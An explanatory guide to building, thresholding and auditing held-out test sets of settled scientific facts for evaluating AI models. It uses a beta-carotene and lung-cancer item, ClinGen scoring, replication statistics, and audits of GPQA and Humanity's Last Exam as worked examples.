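# Held-out test sets of settled scientific facts: building them, weighting them, keeping them current

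## What a held-out set of settled facts is and what it is for

A held-out set of settled facts is a collection of scientific claims that experts regard as established. Its builders keep the claims out of an AI model's training data, test the model on them, and use the share of right answers to judge how far people can trust what the model writes about science. The method comes from ordinary machine learning. CAS, the chemical-information division of the American Chemical Society, describes how engineers keep some examples out of training, run them through the trained model and count how often it is right. This works well for a spam filter because a person can read a message and tell whether it is spam. For a scientific claim, someone first has to work out the right answer from the literature, which changes as new studies are published.

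### One item in full

The body turns beta-carotene, an orange pigment in carrots and other vegetables, into vitamin A. Suppose the question is whether smokers who take it as a supplement lower their risk of lung cancer. They do not. In two large randomised trials (trials in which chance decides who gets the treatment), the people on beta-carotene developed more lung cancer than the people without it. The results of the Finnish trial, ATBC, appeared in *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994), and those of the American trial, CARET, two years later in *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A*. A later review, Cochrane's *Drugs for preventing lung cancer in healthy people*, covers 12 randomised trials of vitamins and minerals. As an item in a test set, the case looks like this:

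| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Do beta-carotene supplements of 20 mg a day or more lower the risk of lung cancer in people who smoke? |
| Answer | No |
| Evidence | Two randomised trials (ATBC and CARET) and a review of all such trials (Cochrane) |
| Certainty grade | High |
| Freeze date | May 2019, when the search for that review ended |

A certainty grade is a rating of how far people can rely on a body of evidence, here high, moderate, low or very low. The freeze date is the date up to which the builders considered evidence for a given version of the set.

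The ATBC investigators gave 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 either 20 mg of beta-carotene a day, vitamin E, both, or a placebo for five to eight years. Lung cancer was 18% more common among the men who took beta-carotene, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 3 to 36%. The bottom of that range is close to zero, so the ATBC result alone might have passed for chance, but a second trial, CARET, makes that hard to believe. Its investigators gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers either a placebo or 30 mg of beta-carotene a day with a large dose of vitamin A. The risk of lung cancer was 28% higher on the supplements (interval 4 to 57%), and the investigators stopped the trial 21 months early. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET*, a fuller analysis, describes the results as "highly consistent"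 with the Finnish ones. But nobody in CARET took beta-carotene without vitamin A, so that trial alone cannot show which of the two caused the harm.

Cochrane's pooled estimate for smokers and asbestos workers, from three trials, is a smaller increase of 10%, with an interval of 1 to 20%. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, which is a good reason to test only the direction. The reviewers list the estimate under "vitamin A", a heading that appears to include beta-carotene, so a builder who copied the heading without reading the trials would record a different claim.

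The answer also depends on the qualifiers in the question. *Randomised β-carotene supplementation and incidence of cancer and cardiovascular disease in women* tallies seven trials. Two found more lung cancer and four found neither benefit nor harm. The other found fewer cancer deaths, but its participants were poorly nourished adults in China who also took vitamin E and selenium. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Lung Cancer Prevention (PDQ®)*, high doses of β-carotene make no substantive difference to lung cancer in nonsmokers.

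Official US advice is consistent with the answer. In *Vitamin, Mineral, and Multivitamin Supplementation to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of volunteer experts, recommends against beta-carotene for preventing either disease, but with only "moderate certainty" that the harms outweigh the benefits. This is compatible with the "high" in the table because the two grades apply to different claims. The task force graded the overall balance of harm and benefit for adults in general, while Cochrane graded one outcome in smokers and asbestos workers. A builder therefore cannot apply a certainty grade from one claim to another, even a closely related one.

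Turck, Bohn and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, advise smokers to avoid beta-carotene supplements altogether. They also found no new high-dose trials since the authority's earlier assessments, and they cite a United Nations expert committee's view that nobody can ethically gather more data from heavy smokers. So the answer is unusually unlikely to change, whatever happens to the bodies that issue the advice. (The American task force had not met for a year when Howard and Luhby (2026), in *The task force that shapes Americans’ preventive care has not met*, reported on it in March; eight new members joined in September, according to HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026).)

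### Why earlier studies suggested a benefit

Before 1994, "yes" was a reasonable answer. *Diet, smoking and lung cancer* traces the idea to a 1975 report by Bjelke that people who consumed more vitamin A might get less lung cancer. By 1981 other researchers had attributed the possible benefit to beta-carotene and related compounds instead. Later studies gave the idea strong support. According to *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids*, all nine major studies that compared the diets of lung cancer patients with those of other people found lower risk at higher intake, and seven studies of beta-carotene in the blood found the same pattern after adjusting for tobacco use.

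All of these studies were observational, meaning the researchers recorded what people ate and who fell ill but didn't assign anyone's diet. People who eat a lot of vegetables differ in other ways from people who don't, and smoking is probably the most important difference here. The National Cancer Institute puts a current smoker's risk of lung cancer at about 20 times a nonsmoker's, rising with the number of cigarettes and the years of smoking. Because that effect is so large, even a modest error in measuring how much people smoke can make the foods lighter smokers eat look protective. Random assignment removes the problem because heavy and light smokers end up in both groups in similar proportions.

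Beta-carotene may also have been a marker for something else in the vegetables. *Blood concentrations of carotenoids and retinol and lung cancer risk* raises this possibility, and the early data hinted at it, since most of the studies found a stronger trend with fruit and vegetables than with carotenoids themselves. The trial supplements also supplied 5 to 10 times as much beta-carotene as a normal diet, and in heavy smokers that much may promote oxidation, the kind of chemical damage that people hoped it would prevent. Faulty memory probably explains less. *Fruit and vegetables and cancer risk* warns that illness can bias patients' reports of their usual diet, but studies that measured blood levels before anyone fell ill also found the association.

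People with more beta-carotene in their blood do still seem to get less lung cancer, as the observational research found. The mistake was to infer that taking beta-carotene pills would lower the risk. The test question "Does beta-carotene protect against lung cancer?" therefore has two defensible answers.

### The basic terms

An *item* is one claim or question in the test set, with its answer and the evidence for that answer. The *answer key* is the full list of answers that testers use to mark a model. A *held-out set* consists of items absent from the data that developers use to train or tune a model. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in training data, or in material that the model can look up during the test, for example with a web search tool. A claim is *settled* for a given set when it meets that set's stated threshold of evidence on a stated date.

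In a *systematic review*, researchers gather and appraise all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. Cochrane's reviewers, for instance, searched three databases for trials from 1974 to May 2019, and four of them independently chose which trials to include. A *replication* is a new test of an earlier claim with independent evidence. CARET counts as a replication of ATBC even though it was already running when ATBC's results came out. A *registry* is a public record in which researchers enter a study before they know its results, and often add the results afterwards. A builder can use a registry to find trials that finished but were never published in a journal.

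### Source, consensus and truth

People who say a model is "factually accurate" may mean that its statements match the sources it cites, that they match what experts agree on, or that they are true. A statement can meet one of these standards and fail another.

A model could state that beta-carotene's harm to smokers does not depend on the dose and cite *From laboratory to clinic*, a 2025 review that describes the harm as apparently independent of dosage. The statement would pass a check against its source. But a year earlier, Turck and colleagues had concluded that the available data were too poor to describe any relation between dose and harm. The statement has a citation but no consensus behind it, and nobody knows whether it is true.

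Matching statements to sources is common because it is the easiest of these checks, since a person or another model only has to read the source. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object to relying on it for the long research reports that AI systems now write, because the cited paper may be out of date or in dispute, or the system may have picked it to suit the conclusion. Establishing consensus takes more work, and asking one expert is not enough. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the material that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields, and the specialists, working unaided, judged 60.8% of them correctly. The figure doesn't measure how often experts are wrong about their subjects, because most of the hidden claims contained planted errors and the specialists were working through long reports, but it does suggest that a single expert's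 verdict is a poor substitute for a review of the evidence.

Readers want a score that measures truth, but builders have no direct access to it, so the answer key records expert consensus as of the freeze date. The score therefore measures agreement with that consensus, and how well it also measures truth depends on how strict the threshold of evidence was. *Fruit and vegetables and cancer risk* describes a widespread belief in the early 1990s that eating more fruit and vegetables would cut cancer rates substantially. A set built in 1993 by polling experts might well have listed beta-carotene as protective, and a model that disagreed would have lost a mark despite being right. A rule requiring large randomised trials in smokers would have excluded the claim, because the ATBC trial had yet to report.

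### The central difficulty

Settled facts are widely published, so a model has probably read them. Facts that no model has read are seldom settled.

The beta-carotene result has been in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 1994. American and European authorities have based advice on it, and reviews still repeat it. *Lycopene, Carotenoids, and Retinoids in Cancer Chemoprevention* (2026), for example, includes CARET's 28% figure. Builders can hide an item's wording, but its answer is already public. Under a literal reading of the definition above, nearly every settled fact is contaminated before anyone has written a question about it. A right answer might mean that the model can weigh randomised trials against observational studies, but it might equally mean that the model is repeating a conclusion that appeared many times in its training data.

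Newer facts have the opposite problem. A result from last month is in no model's training data, but it usually comes from a single study that nobody has repeated. ATBC was in that position from 1994 until CARET reported. Its result was new and surprising, and the confidence interval started at 3%. CAS makes the broader point that the hardest and most valuable questions may have no settled answer to check against.

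How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants a tool that gets established facts right has little reason to care whether the model reasons or remembers. A model has often read the wrong answer as well as the right one. The 2026 review describes several cohort studies linking beta-carotene with *lower* lung cancer risk just before it discusses CARET in the same paragraph, and the older literature contains many similar findings. An item of this kind at least tests which of two published answers the model gives, which a question about the boiling point of water would not. There are partial solutions, such as using claims that became settled only after a model's training ended, but each has drawbacks.

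### Who uses the score

A developer can run the set on every new version of a model and compare the score with the previous version's. If accuracy on medical items drops after a change in training, the developer must decide whether to undo the change or delay the release. Developers are also best placed to spoil the set by accident. If they keep adjusting a model until its score rises, the held-out items in effect become training material, even though the model was never trained on them directly.

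Outside evaluators, such as a government institute or a journal, have to decide whether to back a developer's claim that a model is reliable. The model's score on a held-out set gives them little evidence for that claim unless they can show that the developer never had the items.

A scientist choosing a tool must decide which system to use in one field and how much of its output to check by hand. An overall score can mislead her. Suppose a system gets 460 of 500 items right, or 92%. If the 40 errors are spread across all of science, a lung cancer researcher might settle for spot checks. If 30 of them fall among the 60 items on clinical trials, the system is wrong on half the items of the kind she needs. CAS warns that one wrong answer can send a research programme in the wrong direction for months.

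### The work in order

1. Choose the claims, having first written down the threshold of evidence and the freeze date.
2. Write the questions, and have people who did not write them check the answer key.
3. Where good studies disagree, decide what the answer should be, or leave the claim out.
4. Keep the set out of training data and, during the test, out of reach of the model's search tools.
5. Run the model, mark its answers against the key, and work out how much of the score could be chance.
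6. Revise the key as replications and registry results arrive, and give each version its own freeze date.
7. Find out whether models that score well are also more accurate on claims that nobody had settled when they took the test.

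## Deciding which claims are settled enough to include

A builder first has to decide how much evidence to require for a claim. Some builders of comparable collections accept a claim based on one paper, while others require years of independent results and a panel of specialists to review them.

### One paper, or one well-cited review

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes SciFact, a dataset for testing programs that check scientific claims. The claims come from sentences in biomedical articles that cite earlier work. Annotators turned each sentence into a short claim without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then read the abstract and recorded whether it supported the claim, refuted it or contained too little information to decide. Of the dataset's 1,409 claims, 1,278 have only one cited abstract. Annotators labelled 232 claim-abstract pairs twice,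 with agreement of 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each label describes how one abstract bears on one claim. Wadden and colleagues assign no overall truth value to a claim, and they point out that doing so accurately would take a systematic review by a team of experts. *SciFact-Open* (2022), a later test collection that draws its evidence from 500,000 documents, uses the same kind of label. No claim in the original dataset has one abstract supporting it and another contradicting it, but the team found such conflicts when they tried their software on claims about COVID-19. For the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had worked well against coronavirus, the software found one abstract reporting that virus levels fell and another reporting that the treatment had failed.

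A builder who copied SciFact's "supports" labels into an answer key would be treating a single abstract as enough to settle a claim. By that standard, any of the early studies that linked dietary carotenoids to less lung cancer could have led to a misleading item about beta-carotene in the test set.

A review is a better starting point than a single study, because its authors have at least looked at the papers that disagree. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) use reviews to build SciFactCheck, a test of how accurately models write about science in five broad fields. For four of the fields, they took survey and review papers with more than 100 citations, on the assumption that such papers contain knowledge the community has validated. A language model extracted concepts from the titles and abstracts, and people corrected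 the list. The arts and humanities had too few such papers, so those concepts come from an encyclopedia of philosophy. Each field has 500 concepts.

This rule selects a topic. The model under test writes a paragraph about it, and software checks the paragraph's statements against the survey paper or a web search. That suits a test of open-ended writing, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether a particular claim is settled. Citation count is also a weak filter, because it measures how much attention a review has had, and a review keeps its citations after later work overturns its conclusions. Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe their sources as a starting point for more sophisticated checks, which seems right.

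### Panels and points

The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) is funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Its expert panels judge, among other things, whether variants in a particular gene cause a particular disease. They combine expert judgement with a points system, and the rules are specific enough for someone building a test set in another field to adapt.

*Evaluating the Clinical Validity of Gene-Disease Associations* (Strande, Riggs and colleagues, 2017) describes the scoring. Curators read the literature and award points for two kinds of evidence. Genetic evidence comes from people, for example patients who carry a suspicious variant, or families in which the variant and the disease occur together. It can contribute at most 12 points. Experimental evidence comes from laboratory work on proteins, cells and animals, and can contribute at most 6. The caps stop many weak studies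 from adding up to a strong classification. Laboratory evidence alone can't move a gene out of the bottom class, because every higher class requires at least one human variant with a plausible causal role.

The total gives a provisional class. These are the conditions in ClinGen's *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process Standard Operating Procedure* (2022):

| Class | Points | Independent evidence required |
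| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | Below 7 | None |
| Moderate | 7 to 11 | None |
| Strong | 12 or more | At least two separate studies |
| Definitive | 12 or more | In general, at least two independent publications over at least three years |

The last two classes have the same range of points but differ in how long the finding has held up. Suppose several groups publish on a new gene within a single year, and their evidence earns 10 genetic points and 5 experimental ones. With 15 points, the gene is Strong. It can become Definitive without earning another point if the finding holds up over three years and nobody produces convincing evidence against it. The 2017 version was slightly stricter and also required more than two publications. If the three-year rule were applied to trials, it would have kept beta-carotene's harm to smokers out of a test set in 1996, when CARET's results matched ATBC's,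 and let it in at about 1997. A year's delay is acceptable for a claim that will stay in the set for a long time.

ClinGen neither adds nor subtracts points for contradictory evidence. Strande and colleagues argue that the weight of such evidence differs too much from gene to gene for a standard deduction, so curators describe it in words and experts decide whether it outweighs the other evidence. Ambry Genetics, a commercial testing laboratory, does subtract points. Case-control studies (comparisons of people with and without the disease) that find no significant association can lower a gene's score by 1 to 18 points, and a total below zero makes the relationship "Disputed". Deductions are easier to apply consistently, but ClinGen's approach looks safer for a test set because a person reviews any claim that faces a credible contradiction, and a builder can usually do without a doubtful claim.

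The scoring is fairly reproducible. In Strande and colleagues' trial of the system, two curators working independently reached the same class for 29 of 31 gene-disease pairs. Disease experts agreed with the provisional class for 27 pairs and differed by one class on the other four. These figures may slightly overstate reproducibility, because the group had used several of the same pairs as benchmarks when it set the points. Experts can also supply missing evidence. In one of the four disagreements, the expert knew of a published experiment that the curators had missed.

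According to *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms* (Wright, Thaxton and colleagues, 2024), ClinGen curators can move a score away from its default within a fixed range, but they must give a reason, which ClinGen publishes with the result. A small team can copy that practice but not ClinGen's workforce, which *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)* (2025) reports as more than 2,500 active panel members from 67 countries. For genetics items, the obvious course is to use ClinGen's own verdicts and record their dates. In other fields, a builder might require a "high" rating under GRADE, the system Cochrane uses to grade the certainty of evidence.

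"Definitive" describes the strength of the evidence that variants in a gene can cause a disease, not the size of their effect. Many people with a variant in a Definitive gene may never develop the disease. An item based on the classification should therefore cover only whether variants in the gene can cause the disease, not how often they do.

### How often findings replicate

ClinGen's requirement for independent publications rests on the assumption that a finding is much more likely to be true if it has been replicated. Some of the best evidence on how often findings replicate comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The teams registered their plans in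 advance, put them through peer review and used the original materials where they could. Their samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one.

Replications produced a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the individual claims. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation *r* where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

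Statistical significance is only one way to define a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the most generous, a paper passes if the original and new data combined give a significant result, which favors the claim because every original result was positive. Under the strictest, a paper passes only if the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, so a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure.

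A hypothetical claim with typical numbers shows how a replication can succeed by some criteria and fail by others. Suppose the original study had 206 participants and found *r* = 0.25, and the replication had 545 and found *r* = 0.10 (the medians in SCORE). By the usual approximation, the replication's confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. This excludes zero, so the replication succeeds by the significance criterion. It also excludes 0.25, so the replication fails by the strictest criterion. It fails again if the new estimate has to fall inside the original study's confidence interval, about 0.12 to 0.37. But the estimate is just inside the prediction interval, about 0.09 to 0.39, which is wider because it allows for error in both studies, so the replication succeeds by that criterion.

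A rule such as "replicated once" therefore admits different claims depending on how the builder defines replication, and the builder may never have written that definition down. The definition should depend on the item's wording. If the item asks only about the direction of an effect, as the beta-carotene item does, a significant result in the same direction is a reasonable test. If the item states a size, the test should be one of the interval criteria, and an item giving the hypothetical correlation as 0.25 should stay out.

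The rule also has to count failed replications. A claim with one successful replication and four failed ones has still replicated once. If five teams test a false claim and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the right direction, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 12%. A builder who stops searching the literature after finding one successful replication will include some false claims.

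Reanalysing the original data is cheaper than collecting new data, but it is a poor substitute. When SCORE repeated the original analyses on the original data, the results were at least approximately the same for 74% of 143 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The programme's researchers found only weak relationships between measures of credibility, so passing this check is only weak evidence that a claim will survive a new study. Forecasts of replication by people or software cannot replace new data either.

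### What one replication is worth

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much a single success should raise the odds that a claim is true. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the new result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Start with even odds, 1 to 1. Suppose the replication has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the claim is true, and a 2.5% chance of success if it is false. (The conventional 5% false-positive rate covers both directions, and half of it falls in the right one.) After a success:

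odds = 1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.025) = 36, which is a probability of 36 ÷ 37, or about 97%.

Now a second team runs a replication of the same power and fails. A failure has a 10% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 97.5% chance if it is false:

odds = 36 × (0.10 ÷ 0.975) ≈ 3.7, which is a probability of about 79%.

A builder could truthfully describe every claim with this record as replicated, yet about one in five would be false, which is far too many for an answer key.

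The even odds are an assumption. About half of SCORE's papers replicated, but that doesn't justify the assumption, because the share of papers that replicate can differ from the share of claims that are true. A true claim can fail to replicate, especially when the real effect is smaller than the original study suggested. With 545 participants, a replication is almost certain to find a significant result if the true correlation is 0.25, but the chance falls to about 65% if the correlation is 0.10 and about 21% if it is 0.05. False claims can also replicate if both studies share a flaw. The replication rate also depends on the criterion used, and other criteria give 29% and 75% for the same replications.

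With other starting points, and the same power and error rate, the results are:

| Probability before any replication | After one success | After one success and one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 29% |
| 50% | 97% | 79% |
| 80% | 99% | 94% |

A surprising claim that became well known because it was surprising probably belongs nearer the top row.

The 2.5% is also an assumption, and probably an optimistic one, because it allows only for chance. In SCORE, 9.7% of papers had a significant replication result in the opposite direction to the original, which chance would produce only about 2.5% of the time if the true effects were zero. Some of these may be real effects that run the other way in a new setting, and others may come from flaws in one of the studies. Either way, significant results seem to occur where they shouldn't more often than the 2.5% rate suggests. If a false claim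 has a 10% chance of a successful replication, one success raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 90%, and a later failure in a replication with the same power brings it back to 50%. Two successes and no failures still raise it to about 99%, which is a good argument for requiring at least two successful replications.

This arithmetic assumes that the studies are independent, but an original study and its replication may share confounders or faulty measurements, as Tyner and colleagues point out. Someone who counted the nine diet studies described earlier as nine replications of "beta-carotene prevents lung cancer" would have calculated that the claim was almost certainly true, but the trials then contradicted it. A threshold should therefore require at least one result from a design that could have exposed the most likely error, which for beta-carotene meant a randomised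 trial.

### Claims whose correct answer is no

A model that agreed with everything would get full marks on a test set of only true claims, so the set also needs negative items. These are harder to establish because a study can show that an effect exists but not that it is exactly zero. It can only show that the effect is probably smaller than some amount. A replication with 545 participants that found a correlation of exactly zero would still be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.08 in either direction. Published papers also report few null results. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims had statistically significant results.

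Drug-safety researchers ran into this problem when they needed known answers to test their methods. *Defining a reference set to support methodological research in drug safety* (Ryan, Schuemie and colleagues, 2013) describes the set produced by the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). It contains 399 pairs, each matching a drug with one of four possible harms: acute liver injury, acute kidney injury, heart attack or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. For 165 pairs, there is evidence that the drug causes the harm. The other 234 are "negative controls", in which it supposedly does not. The team systematically reviewed the literature and used software to search product labels for evidence. Positive pairs needed support from trials, observational studies or case reports, while negative controls needed only an absence of evidence for a causal link.

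In *Evidence of Misclassification of Drug-Event Associations Classified as Gold Standard 'Negative Controls'*, Hauben, Aronson and Ferner (2016) searched the medical literature for associations between the drugs and harms in those negative controls. They concluded that 40 of the 234 controls (17%) were, or might have been, misclassified.

If all 40 are wrong, a method that classified every pair correctly would agree with the key on only 359 of the 399, or 90%. A worse method that shared the key's errors could score higher. The real number of errors may be lower, since the 40 include doubtful cases and a published association doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. But doubtful pairs don't belong in a set of settled facts either. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* uses the same 399 pairs to study language models, where the problem could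 be worse because a model may have been trained on the reports that the key's compilers missed.

Later reference sets have the same problem. For *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions*, the researchers paired drugs at random, dropped pairs that appeared in online lists of interactions, added a random harm and ran an automatic search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers. If the search returned nothing, the combination became a negative control. The paper acknowledges that this shows only a lack of published evidence. An empty search is especially weak evidence for an obscure combination, because the most likely explanation is that nobody has studied it. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* uses a stricter rule, which excludes a harm if it appears as an expected reaction on the label of any drug in the same class. This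 is better because related drugs often share side effects, but it still relies on an absence of reports.

ClinGen separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, and a test set should do the same. The 2017 trial classified the link between the gene PMS2 and hereditary pancreatic cancer as "No Reported Evidence", and the link between TMPO and a disease of the heart muscle as "Refuted". Of the two, only the TMPO link could supply a negative item. The preliminary class for RAD51D and breast cancer was "Disputed", but the expert changed it to "Limited", partly because the existing studies were too small to rule out a role for the gene. A test builder who had taken "Disputed" to mean "false" would have had no good basis for that answer.

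The easiest sound way to produce a false claim is to reverse a settled positive one. If good trials show that a treatment raises a risk, the claim that it lowers the risk is false. SciFact's refuted claims were made this way. An expert wrote the reversals and avoided giveaway words such as "not". A model that saw only the claims, without any abstracts, did poorly, so the wording probably gave little away. The drawback is that nobody may ever have believed the reversed claim. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) contrasts SciFact with HealthVer, a COVID-19 dataset whose contradicted claims had really been made by people, and describes HealthVer's claims as more challenging.

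The most useful negative items test beliefs that were once respectable but that strong studies later contradicted, such as the belief that beta-carotene supplements prevent cancer, though few such items exist. An item about "no effect" should name a limit, for example by asking whether a treatment cuts a risk by more than 10%, and the builder should include the item only if the confidence interval excludes a larger reduction.

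### The cost of admitting only the clearest claims

A strict threshold makes the answer key more reliable but the set less representative. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* (2025) reports on 111 gene-disease relationships, of which 78 were Definitive, 9 Strong, 15 Moderate and 9 Limited. A builder who takes only the Definitive ones keeps 70% of the list. A model that is right about 98% of those 78 relationships and 70% of the other 33 would score 98% on the test set, but its accuracy over the whole list would be about 90%. The gap is easy to overlook because in practice nobody could calculate the second figure, since many of the 33 have no answer secure enough to mark against.

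Clear claims also tend to be easy, since they usually have large effects and little conflicting literature, and textbooks repeat them. Convenience also favours easy claims. Most of SciFact's claims come from sentences that cite a single paper, because early experiments showed that these sentences gave specific claims that were easy to verify. In drug safety, some researchers want tests to use side effects that are only just emerging, since a method can look good by finding well-known ones. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* follows this advice by taking its positive cases from reactions added to US product labels between 2016 and 2019. A set of settled facts can partly do the same by favouring claims that only recently became settled enough to include.

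The threshold also affects which subjects appear. A rule that requires randomised trials excludes nearly all of geology and astronomy, and ClinGen's rules work only for diseases caused by a single gene. Even in SCORE, which began with a random sample of papers, the mix of subjects shifted as teams took on the replications they had the skills and money to do. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers but 35.4% of those with completed replications, while education fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

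Tyner and colleagues published the counts at each stage, so readers can see the drift. A test-set builder can do the same by drawing candidate claims at random from a defined pool, such as the main conclusions of all systematic reviews from certain years, and applying the threshold to every one. The builder should then publish how many candidates each field began with and how many met the threshold. Claims that miss the threshold but have moderate evidence can go into a separate tier with graded labels, which record each answer as a probability, provided this tier is left out of the main score.

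## Writing the questions and checking the answer key

A claim can meet a strict threshold of evidence and still make a bad test question. The person who has to turn it into a question with one right answer can misread a study, drop a condition or write a sentence that specialists read in two ways. In one well-known test written mostly by academics, specialists later disputed more than one answer in ten. Builders should expect errors in the answer key and plan how to find them.

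### From draft to finished item

A small team can do the work in five steps:

1. A specialist writes the question, the answer and a rationale, which is a short explanation of why the answer is right. The rationale names its sources and the result in each that supports the answer.
2. A second specialist in the same narrow field answers the question from the literature without seeing the key or the rationale, and writes a rationale too.
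3. Where the two answers differ, a third person adjudicates. She reads both rationales without knowing who wrote which, then keeps the answer, changes it, rewords the question or drops the item.
4. The builder files the final rationale with the item, along with a note of any disagreement.
5. Once the set is complete, specialists who took no part in writing it recheck a random sample, including items that nobody disputed.

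Suppose the first draft of the beta-carotene item had been "Does beta-carotene protect against lung cancer?" The writer is thinking of pills and answers "no", while the second specialist is thinking of blood levels and answers "yes". The adjudicator sees that both rationales are sound and rewrites the question to specify supplements in smokers. If the second specialist had seen the key first, she would probably have read the question as the writer meant it, and the ambiguity would have remained.

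Huang and colleagues saw something similar in the pilot for DeepFact, their study of how well specialists check AI-written research reports. Second annotators whose expertise was slightly off the topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate. Even specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes on a report about another branch. The paper gives no figures for this, but it is a good reason to keep the second answer blind and to match annotators closely to questions.

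Even when specialists agree blind, they can both be wrong, because they read the same reviews and can pick up the same mistake. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and every specialist gets the same 5 wrong because of something like a misleading sentence in a standard review. On the other 95, each specialist errs 5% of the time, independently. Two specialists will agree on about 91 of the 100 questions. They will both be wrong on about 5 of those, nearly all of them the questions that mislead every specialist. A third specialist who relied on the same review would get those questions wrong too, but someone who went back to the original trials might not.

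The random audit estimates how many errors remain. If specialists recheck 100 items and find none, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If they find 5, the rate could be from about 2% to 11%, and the builder should consider rechecking the whole set. Auditors also miss errors, so it helps to include some items with deliberately wrong answers. If the auditors catch 80% of these planted errors and find 4 genuine ones, the actual number of genuine errors is closer to 5, provided they are about as easy to spot.

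### GPQA's two rounds of expert answers

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2024) describes the best-known model for this procedure, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The writers had doctorates or were working towards them. Each wrote a question with four options and an explanation of the answer. Another expert in the field answered it and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a different expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried the question with free use of the web. The writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the non-experts failed.

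The experts chose the listed answer 65% of the time. The non-experts chose it 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing would have given 25%. The non-experts' low score was a success because Rein and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer with a search engine.

The first figure is harder to interpret, because an expert who misses a question may have found an error in the key or may have made a mistake. The experts saw the writer's explanation after answering, and their accuracy rises to 74% if one discounts clear mistakes that they then recognised as their own. But someone who has just read a confident explanation may concede too easily, so the true figure might be lower.

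GPQA's questions were meant to be very hard, but those in a settled-fact set don't have to be. If a specialist with time and access to the literature can't reach the listed answer, the question needs rewriting or dropping. GPQA's strictest subset, Diamond, follows a similar rule. Its 198 questions were chosen because the experts agreed with the key and most of the non-experts did not.

The bonus for expert agreement is worth copying because it gives the writer a reason to make the question clear as well as difficult. The next large test of this kind used a different incentive.

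### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of very difficult academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Scale AI, a data company. They aimed to write questions that the leading models of the time could not answer. The published version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the stages of selection.

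Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. The organisers rejected questions the models got right, though a multiple-choice question could stay if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times, mainly to help the contributor improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions, including a public set of 2,500. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made every successful contributor a co-author.

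Contributors had to supply a full rationale, as in GPQA. But Phan and colleagues told reviewers they didn't have to verify all of it if that would take more than five minutes, and no specialist had to answer the question blind. Contributors could also base questions on unpublished research. A set of settled facts should never allow this, because nobody outside the contributor's laboratory can check the answer.

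### Two audits of the same exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used one of these agents, Crow, and independent specialists to compare the answers and rationales for the 321 questions with published research. About half of the answers had support in the literature, about 20% depended on how one read the question or the evidence, and 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, directly conflicted with peer-reviewed work.

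Some reports of the audit went further. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, for instance, describes the answers as incorrect or misleading. A conflict with published papers is a good reason to suspect an answer, but papers can also be wrong, and a careless auditor could find several that seem to contradict the beta-carotene item. The margin of 3.7 points also looks too small, since a simple 95% interval for 93 questions out of 321 would be about 5 points either side.

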